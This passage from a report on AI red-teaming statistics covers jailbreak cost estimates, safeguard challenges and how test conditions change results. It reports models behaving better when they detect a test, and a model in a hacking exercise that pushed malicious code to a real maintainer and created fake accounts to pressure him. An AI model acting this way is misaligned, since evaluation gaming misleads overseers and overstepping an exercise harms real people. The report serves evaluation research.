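| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | More than $14,000 | More than $14,000 |

A yes-or-no test would put Grok and Gemini together as models with a universal jailbreak. The cost shows that Grok was about five times cheaper to break. The $58 is a simple average, the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The *AI Security Leaderboard* also has a more careful estimate, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops on finding it:

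$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried before success} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

The second factor includes a correction for near-duplicates. If ten successful attacks are all versions of one idea, the model has one weakness, and an attacker searching at random may take longer to find it than to find one of ten separate weaknesses. The third factor accounts for the attacker's need to check that a jailbreak is reliable. FAR.AI assumes eight attempts to screen each candidate and 103 to confirm a promising one. On this measure, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs $102 with Grok and $307 with Gemini. Changing the assumptions changes the dollar amounts but not the order of the models.

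For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke, the $14,000 is a minimum set by the limit of the test. If more than about 0.3% of the possible combinations had been universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would have contained at least one with 95% probability. FAR.AI converted that limit into the dollar figure. Because both models have the same minimum, the leaderboard cannot rank them, and either might cost $20,000 or $20 million to break. The random search also cannot separate any of the four models on biological weapons, because it found no universal jailbreak for them in any model. A graded measure helps only when the test produces both failures and successes.

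Time is another possible scale. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Recording only whether each system was broken would not have shown this increase.

FAR.AI used three automated scorers, and an attack counted as successful only if it satisfied all three. Compared with human labels, the scorers missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. They missed 24.7% of the successes on Gemini and 23.0% on an earlier Grok, which is close enough for a fair comparison. Nobody could measure this rate for the Claude and GPT models, because the 200 responses that people checked from earlier versions contained no successful jailbreaks. The missing rate is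 unlikely to affect a comparison between a model with 385 universal jailbreaks and one with none.

The choice of attacks matters more, because FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's answers, which cost too much to run at this scale. It notes that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Contestants in the Arena constantly adjust their attacks. The leaderboard therefore compares models more fairly than a contest does, but it is a weaker test of the most robust ones.

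FAR.AI is mostly careful about what its results establish. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its summary for general readers, states that finding no jailbreak is "not a certificate of safety". The summary is less precise about the weak models, describing $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok that drew out harmful information in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5.

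The contests and the leaderboard also measure different failures, so a model's results on them can differ sharply. When Gray Swan reran its injection attacks, xAI's Grok 4 was among the more robust models, close to OpenAI's. Its successor, Grok 4.5, was the easiest to misuse of the four models FAR.AI tested. This contrast is only suggestive because the versions differ, but a company that has trained its model to resist hijacking has not necessarily trained it to refuse a user who wants help poisoning someone. A claim that one model is safer than another should therefore specify the kind of attack.

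### Anthropic's two tests of its filters

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained from written rules, on two groups, with opposite results. In the first test, it invited experienced jailbreakers to attack a prototype protecting its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. They had two months to find a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and could win up to $15,000. Anthropic counted 183 active participants and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, but none of them found one.

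The second was the public challenge of February 2025. Anthropic estimated that participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held some 300,000 chats. Four people got through all eight questions about chemical weapons. One used a universal jailbreak, another used something close to one, and the other two used different jailbreaks for different questions.

The invited experts failed and the public succeeded, but the two groups attacked different systems. The prototype the experts attacked refused so many harmless questions that Anthropic could not have sold it, and a filter that blocks too much is harder to get past. Before the public challenge, the company retrained the filters to let more through. The questions, prizes and scoring had also changed. Nobody can tell from these two tests whether the second group was better, the second system was weaker, or an extra 3,700 hours would have broken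 the prototype too.

The first result was still useful because it showed that filters of this kind could make a universal jailbreak very hard to find. That had not been obvious, since people had routinely jailbroken models without them. Anthropic also described the result accurately, giving the hours spent and acknowledging the prototype's faults. But the result could not be assumed to hold for the later version. The company's automated test suggested that the new filters were strong, but it did not show that a person with a week to try would fail to get past them.

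Requiring a jailbreak to work on every question also hides partial success. Someone who got nine detailed answers out of ten from the prototype would not have been credited with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic set the bar there because a person making a weapon needs help with many steps, so one answer is not much use. But the two participants who finished the public challenge with several separate jailbreaks got answers to the same eight questions as the winner, using a slower method that might not deter a patient attacker.

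Anthropic first put the filters into a product in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The filters' record since then is mixed but mostly good. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against the classifiers, although its search triggers the filters many times, so a company that monitors its accounts has a chance to notice. FAR.AI left this method, among others, out of its leaderboard. With the attacks it did use, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any domain for either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5. The *AI Security Leaderboard* describes the current safeguards of both Anthropic and OpenAI as imperfect but much more robust than their predecessors, and attributes this to more than a year of work on layered defences. The public challenge was an early part of that work, and the hole it exposed in a trial system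 was useful to the people who had to build the next one.

### OpenAI's open model and its private bounties

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a data science competition website, to people who found new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. Entrants could submit up to five previously unreported problems, such as the model deceiving its user or behaving differently when it detects a test. OpenAI did not give them a list of forbidden questions to work from. A panel judged entries partly on how serious and new each flaw was and whether others could reproduce it.

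This design doesn't produce a success rate or need one, because each entry is meant to show only that a particular failure can happen. Each entry also includes what others need to check it. Because the model is public, anyone can run the same test on the same version years later, which is impossible with a hosted chatbot once its owner has replaced it. The drawback is that the developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so any flaw the contest exposes stays in them.

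OpenAI's private biology bounties of 2026 use a fixed list of questions and bind participants to nondisclosure agreements. Secrecy is reasonable because a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous to publish, but it covers failures as well as successes. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave objects that such agreements suppress findings and that developers judge reported jailbreaks internally, with an incentive to play down their severity. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and so has both experience of the process and an interest in changing it.

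### What a developer may claim when nobody wins

A prize may go unclaimed because the safeguard is strong, but also because few people tried, the best attackers did not apply, or attackers found a weakness and chose not to disclose it. A prize of $25,000 is generous for an afternoon's work but poor pay for three months with no guarantee of success. A criminal who wants the answers themselves has a reason to continue that does not depend on the prize.

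If no one succeeds, a developer can truthfully report how many people tried, roughly how many hours they spent, and what goal they failed to achieve against which version. Anthropic's account of its first test came close to this. Adding the best partial result, such as seven questions out of ten, makes the claim more informative because it shows how close the attackers came. Results from the same people against an unprotected model or a rival's model also help. If they broke the rival's safeguard in an hour but made no progress against the developer's in a month, that is good evidence that the developer's safeguard is the better of the two against that group. If they failed against both, the test may have been too hard for them.

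The developer can't conclude from these results that the model is safe enough to use, because a challenge of five or ten questions covers only one kind of misuse. The results also start to go out of date when the challenge closes. Anthropic's prototype withstood two months of attacks by skilled attackers, but the next version was broken in less than a week of public testing.

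## What counts of successes and failures can prove

Anthropic reported that nobody had broken its prototype, and Gray Swan reported that contestants had broken every model. How much either result shows depends on how likely it would have been if the models had been much safer, or much less safe, than people suppose.

### Why every model breaks

If contestants had spread their 250,000 attempts evenly over the 13 models in the contest that CAISI helped to analyse, each model would have faced about 19,000. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, whatever the outcome of the others. The model would then resist every attempt with probability $0.9999^{19231}$, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one success would be about 85%.

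| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically 100% | 192 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically 100% | 19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17% | 0.2 |

Knowing that a model broke at least once barely helps to identify which row it belongs in. The likelihood ratio measures how much it helps, by dividing the probability of a result under one hypothesis by its probability under another. At least one break is practically certain for a model that breaks once in 100 tries and 85% likely for one that breaks once in 10,000, so the ratio is only 1.2. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 54%.

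The number of breaks is far more informative than the statement that every model broke, because one model should break about 190 times and the other about twice.

All 13 models failed at least once, which was also unsurprising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that human experts and attack programs can consistently elicit harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems. A model with no failures would have been much more surprising, since a model that fails once in 1,000 independent tries would almost never get through 19,000 without failing.

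### Attempts that depend on one another

Real attempts are not independent, because the same people make many of them and learn as they go. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

Suppose a model's only weakness is an idea that one contestant in 100 would think of. The number of contestants then matters more than the number of attempts. With 145 people, about as many as attacked most of the models in the contest, the chance that somebody has the idea is $1-0.99^{145}$, or 77%, whether each person makes ten attempts or a thousand. The model finishes with a perfect record if nobody has the idea, but it could finish with hundreds of failures if even one person does and keeps using it.

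Attacks also differ in how often they work. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, researchers tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks and succeeded 57% of the time on average. When they tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, 25 tries would have raised the average to nearly 100%. It presumably stopped at 80% because some attacks almost never worked, so repeating them added little.

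Such differences can reverse a ranking of attack methods. One method might always work on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of working on each try, whatever the request. Their success rates would be 30% and 10% with one try per request, but 30% and 79% with 15 tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal between two real methods used against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where the method that did worse on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth.

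They also worked out how the success rate grows. If each request has its own chance of success, and those chances follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), then after a large number of tries $N$ the success rate is approximately

$$1 - C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on how the chances vary between requests. A larger $\alpha$ means that persistence pays off sooner. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method. To make such a prediction, organisers have to keep the results for each request separately. An overall success rate does not contain enough information to show how a model would fare against somebody more patient than the contestants.

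### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to weigh a clean result, meaning a test in which nobody finds a failure. Suppose that an unsafe model would respond harmfully to a share $p_u$ of the test prompts, and an acceptable model to a smaller share $p_s$. The unsafe model passes one prompt with probability $1-p_u$, and passes $n$ independent prompts with probability $(1-p_u)^n$. The acceptable model passes them all with probability $(1-p_s)^n$. The likelihood ratio is one divided by the other:

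$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Readers multiply this number by their earlier odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur reports the number in bits, each of which doubles or halves the odds.

The main example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. The rival hypothesis is that the model's harm rate is half of $p_u$, because a halving is the improvement safety reports claim most often. If $p_u$ is 1%, passing every prompt gives a ratio of 0.073, or 3.8 bits. Someone who started at even odds would then put the chance that the model is the unsafe one at 7%. If $p_u$ is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, or 0.4 bits, and the same person would only go from 50% to 44%. At that rate, the unsafe model would pass the whole test 59% of the time.

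The number of prompts a test needs rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm. Cutting the odds of an unsafe model to a tenth takes 458 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. Higher stakes also call for more prompts. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one should release the model only when the odds have fallen to 1 in 100, which takes about twice as many prompts as cutting them to a tenth. Kaur assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Even if all of them were clean, they could not halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000.

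Kaur concludes that critics who call safety tests worthless go too far, and the arithmetic supports this for common harms. Nobody has good figures for how often models would help with something like a biological weapon, so it is unclear whether the worst harms fall above or below the limit.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

The same method works for a test with exactly one failure. The unsafe model is $p_u/p_s$ times as likely to fail on any given prompt, and both models must pass the other $n-1$, so the ratio is

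$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

The table shows the evidence from 520 prompts when the rival hypothesis is that the harm rate is half as high. The amounts are Kaur's, and this report adds the direction of each.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits towards acceptable | 2.8 bits towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits towards acceptable | 0.9 bits towards acceptable |
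| 0.1% | 0.4 bits towards acceptable | 0.6 bits towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards acceptable | 0.96 bits towards unsafe |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits towards acceptable | 0.996 bits towards unsafe |

In the top row, a single failure is evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would have failed about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times. Kaur correctly describes the clean result as the stronger evidence at this harm rate, but both results suggest that the model is acceptable. When the harm rate drops below about 0.27%, a failure becomes evidence that the model is unsafe, while a clean result is still evidence that it is acceptable. Below about 0.13%, the failure is the stronger evidence.

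However rare the harm, a single failure adds at most one bit of evidence for "unsafe" here, because the unsafe model is assumed to fail only twice as often as the acceptable one. The failure can therefore at most double the odds that the model is unsafe. If the unsafe model were instead assumed to fail ten times as often, the limit would be 3.3 bits.

A transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon may seem to provide more than 3.3 bits of evidence, and it can provide much more on a different question, whether the model can produce such an answer at all. If it cannot, the apparent success must be an error. When the chance of such an error is 1%, a success raises the odds that the model can produce the answer by a factor of up to 100. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a model that could give the answer might easily not have done so during the test. Kaur warns against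 comparing the factor of 100 with the ratio for a clean result, since they concern different questions.

However, the chance of error has to be calculated across every attempt in the search. Even the most accurate automated judge in Mu's comparison, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%, would wrongly flag about 20 of 520 harmless responses as jailbreaks. A reported success is therefore weak evidence until someone has read the transcript and reproduced the result.

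### Attacks that succeed against everything

The formula also applies to a team of skilled attackers, although a team is very different from a list of prompts. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with $q_1$, the chance that the team breaks an unsafe model, and $q_0$, the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, the odds that a model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine when the team fails to break it. A list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much at a harm rate of 0.1%.

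Now suppose the team breaks 90% of both kinds. The ratio is 1, so neither a success nor a failure helps identify which kind of model the team faced. A smoke alarm that sounds on 90% of days, whether or not there is a fire, is useless for the same reason. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both examples, so that rate alone cannot show whether a test is worth running.

Organisers can estimate $q_1$ by having the same team attack a model already known to be unsafe. Anthropic's first test of its filters had an informal version of this comparison, since people had routinely jailbroken models without such filters. Estimating $q_0$ is much harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable, and the purpose of the test is to decide which models are acceptable.

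Organisers must also count independent trials rather than attempts. Someone who makes 100 attempts, each based on the result of the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again without knowing about the earlier work. By this standard, the 183 participants in Anthropic's first test amount to at most 183 trials, however many thousands of hours they spent, and fewer if they exchanged ideas.

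### What the calculation takes for granted

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The paper's case for using skilled attackers rather than fixed lists of prompts may suit that company, but anybody can check the mathematics, which Kaur describes as elementary. The assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the mathematics.

The harm rates are assumed, and the figures for attacking teams are invented to illustrate the formula. The prompts must also be roughly independent, but people often write families of them from the same template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the clean result at a 1% harm rate falls from 3.8 bits to roughly 1.1. In Gray Swan's 13-model contest,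 each person made 585 attempts on average. Even a correlation of 0.01 between one person's attempts would reduce the total of 271,588 to the equivalent of about 40,000 independent attempts.

A clean result is also no evidence about ordinary use unless the test prompts resemble what people send. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This criticism is weaker than it appears, because the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers, and no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with. Finally, if a model detected a test and behaved better during it, any clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

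### When two success rates can be compared

Two models' success rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that a comparison is valid only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and each does so accurately. In a drug trial, for instance, a higher survival rate after two years on a new drug than after three years on an old one doesn't show that the new drug is better.

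AI researchers have compared success rates based on unequal numbers of tries. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 prompts, giving each plain prompt, with no jailbreak, one try and the best method about 50. Against Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, the plain prompts had a success rate of 31% and the best method had 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain prompts 50 tries each, with the model set to answer more randomly, the success rate was 83%. Most of the other methods had scored below 60% on this model. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not exactly comparable, but most of the best method's apparent advantage probably came from the extra tries.

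Differences in how failures are counted can be hard to spot. Anthropic's report on its 2023 model Claude 2 listed four failures among 328 prompts, or 1.2%. As Kaur points out, the model had answered each prompt five times, so there were 1,640 responses. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so the share of harmful responses was between 0.24% and 1.2%. If another company reported that 0.5% of its model's responses were harmful, that model could be safer or more dangerous than Claude 2.

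Even when successes are counted the same way, the choice of judge can change which model ranks as safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that used two judges to score attacks on two Anthropic models. A simple rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. A buyer looking for the safer model would have chosen Haiku based on the first results and Sonnet based on the second.

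A fair comparison of two models sometimes requires a different procedure for each. To compare toxic speech in English and French, researchers need one definition of toxic speech but different prompts and judges. Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. At DEF CON, participants were more successful at getting models to make mathematical mistakes than at getting them to excuse human rights violations, but nobody had tried to make the two tasks equally hard, so the gap does not show that the models were better at ethics than at arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the make-up of a red team and its instructions can also change the outcome.

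### Applying this to the four claims

One successful attempt that has been checked and reproduced is still enough to prove that a failure can happen, so the rest of the count matters only for the other three claims.

A claim about how common failures are needs a rate, and an event that found no failures can still put an upper limit on that rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule, used by surgeons, for reports of operations with no complications. After $n$ cases without a complication, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Suppose the invented bank's chatbot had withstood all 20,000 attempts instead of leaking two balances. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 20,000, which would mean seven or eight leaks in the next month's 50,000 attempts. This estimate assumes that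 those attempts resemble the ones at the event.

Many tests are too small to show that one model is safer than another. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect it only 23% of the time. Gray Swan's contest was large enough to rule out luck as the explanation for the gap in attack success rates between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a few skilled people who happened to spend more time on Claude Haiku 4.5 could have produced the gap between its 1.3% rate and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1.0%.

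The hardest claim to support with a tally is that a model is safe enough. When a single failure could be catastrophic, the acceptable failure rate may be far lower than any event could measure. Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* argues that for the most critical software, demonstrating the required reliability is often harder than achieving it.

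One way to address the problem is to record more than success or failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how probable a harmful response is for each test query, even when the model does not give one. It then uses the ten most dangerous queries in the test to predict how dangerous the worst of a million would be. Near misses therefore count as evidence, unlike in an ordinary tally. The prediction depends on the rarest queries continuing the pattern of those ten, and a small test may contain too few extreme queries to reveal it. It also assumes that queries arrive more or less at random from the same source as the test, whereas an attacker searches for the worst one.

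## Experiments on how test conditions change the result

A model's failure rate depends partly on how the model is tested, although the calculations so far have treated it as a fixed number for tests to estimate. Researchers have begun to measure this effect by changing one test condition and keeping the others the same.

### Changing only the instructions

Every red-teaming event begins with instructions to the attackers about what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated, and found 13 ways in which the instructions and the arrangements around them varied. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. One told people to "make the AI behave badly", while another named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories.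 Time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may therefore have little else in common.

To test whether the wording of the instructions matters, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises, including ones run by Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan. An AI model rewrote each of them for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For bodily harm, the target was "physical harm" in the broadest version, loss of life in the middle one, and help with making a particular poison in the most specific. The AI model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a published automated method. The researchers ran every attack against five models that anyone can download. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced a usable response, and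 another AI model scored the responses.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or specific description of the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without or with worked examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without or with definitions of harm | 18.7%, 15.1% |

The effect of specificity varied with the type of harm, which the averages hide. For harm to autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often, at 22.7%, and the intermediate ones least often, at 16.0%. The target model also mattered. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and specific ones 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a notorious danger triggers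 safeguards that a vaguer request avoids. An organiser who asked broadly about physical harm would therefore have recorded a success rate against GLM-5.2 more than twice as high as one who named the poison.

The researchers chose the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, so they can say that changing these caused the differences. The evidence about the other properties is weaker. They measured length only after the rewriting. Long instructions have the highest rate in the table, but short ones have a higher rate once the analysis adjusts for the other differences. Worked examples and definitions came with the original documents, so the gap between 14.4% and 21.7% comes from comparing five documents that also differed in their rules and style. The evidence on definitions is the weakest because it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

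All the attackers were AI models. When the researchers replaced GLM-4.7-Flash with a stronger model, success rates rose and the main patterns stayed the same. People might still respond differently. For example, the researchers suggest that a definition of harm may trigger refusals. If the attacking model was the one refusing, the finding would not apply to human attackers. A person can also misread the instructions or ask an organiser what they mean, as Colin Shea-Blymyer did at GRT-2 before writing his prize-winning report. Feffer and colleagues accept that simulations cannot replace studies with people. The organisers of a large contest could run such a study cheaply by randomly assigning participants different task descriptions.

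Their conclusion that a success rate is "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind it goes too far. By their own estimate, changing the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model multiplies them by about 1.31. Those changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The instructions mattered nearly as much as the model here partly because these five models broke at fairly similar rates. In Gray Swan's 13-model contest, the weakest model broke 17 times as often as the strongest, a far larger difference than any change of wording produced in this study. A reader can take a gap that large seriously without seeing the instructions, provided both models faced the same ones. But if two separate events report rates of 15% and 20%, the wording of the instructions alone could explain the difference.

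### Models that recognise a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some remark that a question looks like a test. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an early study, gave a range of models 313 forbidden requests, each combined with a well-known jailbreak. It tested the models first with no information about the setting, and again after telling them that they were undergoing a formal safety evaluation.

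| Model | Safe answers, no information | Safe answers, told of the test | Reasoning mentioned a test, told of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 100% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 40% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1% | 34% | 80% |

The smallest models hardly reacted to information about the setting, while Mistral Large went from almost always complying to usually refusing. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the test in 80% of its answers and still gave mostly unsafe ones, so recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour. All these models are now old. Few organisers would tell a model that it is in a safety evaluation, which is close to telling it to be careful. When the researchers gave no information, QwQ-32B mentioned a test in 12% of its answers and every other model in fewer than 10%. The study shows that information about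 the setting can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but the study is a poor guide to how much this effect distorts an ordinary test.

In the same study, the researchers gave Mistral Large a memory of its five most recent test exchanges, and 92% of its answers were safe, compared with 15% when the memory held ordinary conversations. They then kept the test exchanges but falsely told the model that nobody was testing it. The model mentioned a test in only 6% of its answers, but 72% of all its answers were still safe. Either it had recognised the test without saying so in writing, or it was imitating the refusals in its memory, and reading its reasoning cannot show which.

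*SayDo* (2026) looked at whether models controlling simulated robots would suspect a test without being given a hint. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This correlation doesn't establish that suspicion made the model safer, because the scenes that look most artificial may also contain the most obvious hazards. In one episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but it still poured the liquid.

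Experiments that alter a model's reasoning provide better evidence of cause. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues, who inserted or removed remarks about testing and found that the rate of covert actions changed. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that making models more or less aware of a test shifted behaviour in different directions in different models. Other researchers trained a model to add a harmless feature to its code only when it believed it was being tested. The feature sometimes appeared even though the model's reasoning never mentioned a test, so counting such mentions can miss cases where a model recognises one.

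Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six approaches on open models and found that their results were only weakly correlated. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links a model's belief that it is in a capability test to a greater willingness to comply, so a model might behave worse when it suspects a capability test than when it suspects a safety test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned testing so often.

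A model's recognition that it is being tested probably distorts a jailbreak contest less than other tests. Contestants' and criminals' messages both look like attacks, so a model that becomes cautious on seeing them would do so in both settings. Recognition becomes a problem when the model reacts to something that only the event contains, such as an obviously invented company. It is more likely to distort tests of how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it, because a model that is cautious in the test may not be cautious in ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to reduce the problem by building a more realistic simulation of a coding agent's workplace. AISI reports that models in this simulation considered the possibility of a test much less often.

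### Telling a model that its target is real

A model can also mistake reality for a test, and then behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

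The model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not at first know how far the model believed this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated the question by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. During a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

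Mythos 5 carried on with the attack or prepared to in every replay, even when the summary included all 16 added facts about the target. Once the summary contained about four of these facts, the model usually answered, when stopped and asked, that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the exercise. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in three of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise those three attacks, which are troubling. But the fall from 25 to three also matters to anyone designing a test, because two organisers who differed only in whether they wrote that prohibition would have reported almost opposite results.

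The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were often poor. It inferred from a file written for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a reason. The errors always favoured continuing, a pattern the researchers call "motivated reasoning".

The wording of the question also changed the result. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

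To see whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers wrote 100 other simulated hacking exercises and ran them on eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
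| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an obstacle blocked it, so it might attack if the exercise were easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because its long reasoning caused 153 of its 200 runs to reach the limit on how much text it could handle before they were due to end.

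The improvement after Mythos 5 is the hardest result to interpret. Mythos 5 suspected a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models suspected one much more often. The later models may behave better or may be better at noticing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell which, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about it.

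GPT-6 Astra's result raises the opposite doubt. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, where an attack would have a victim. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because Mythos 5 just as readily called real people simulated. Their advice is sound for deciding whether a failure can happen, but it does not help estimate how often the failure would happen outside the test.

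### A hacking test and its headlines

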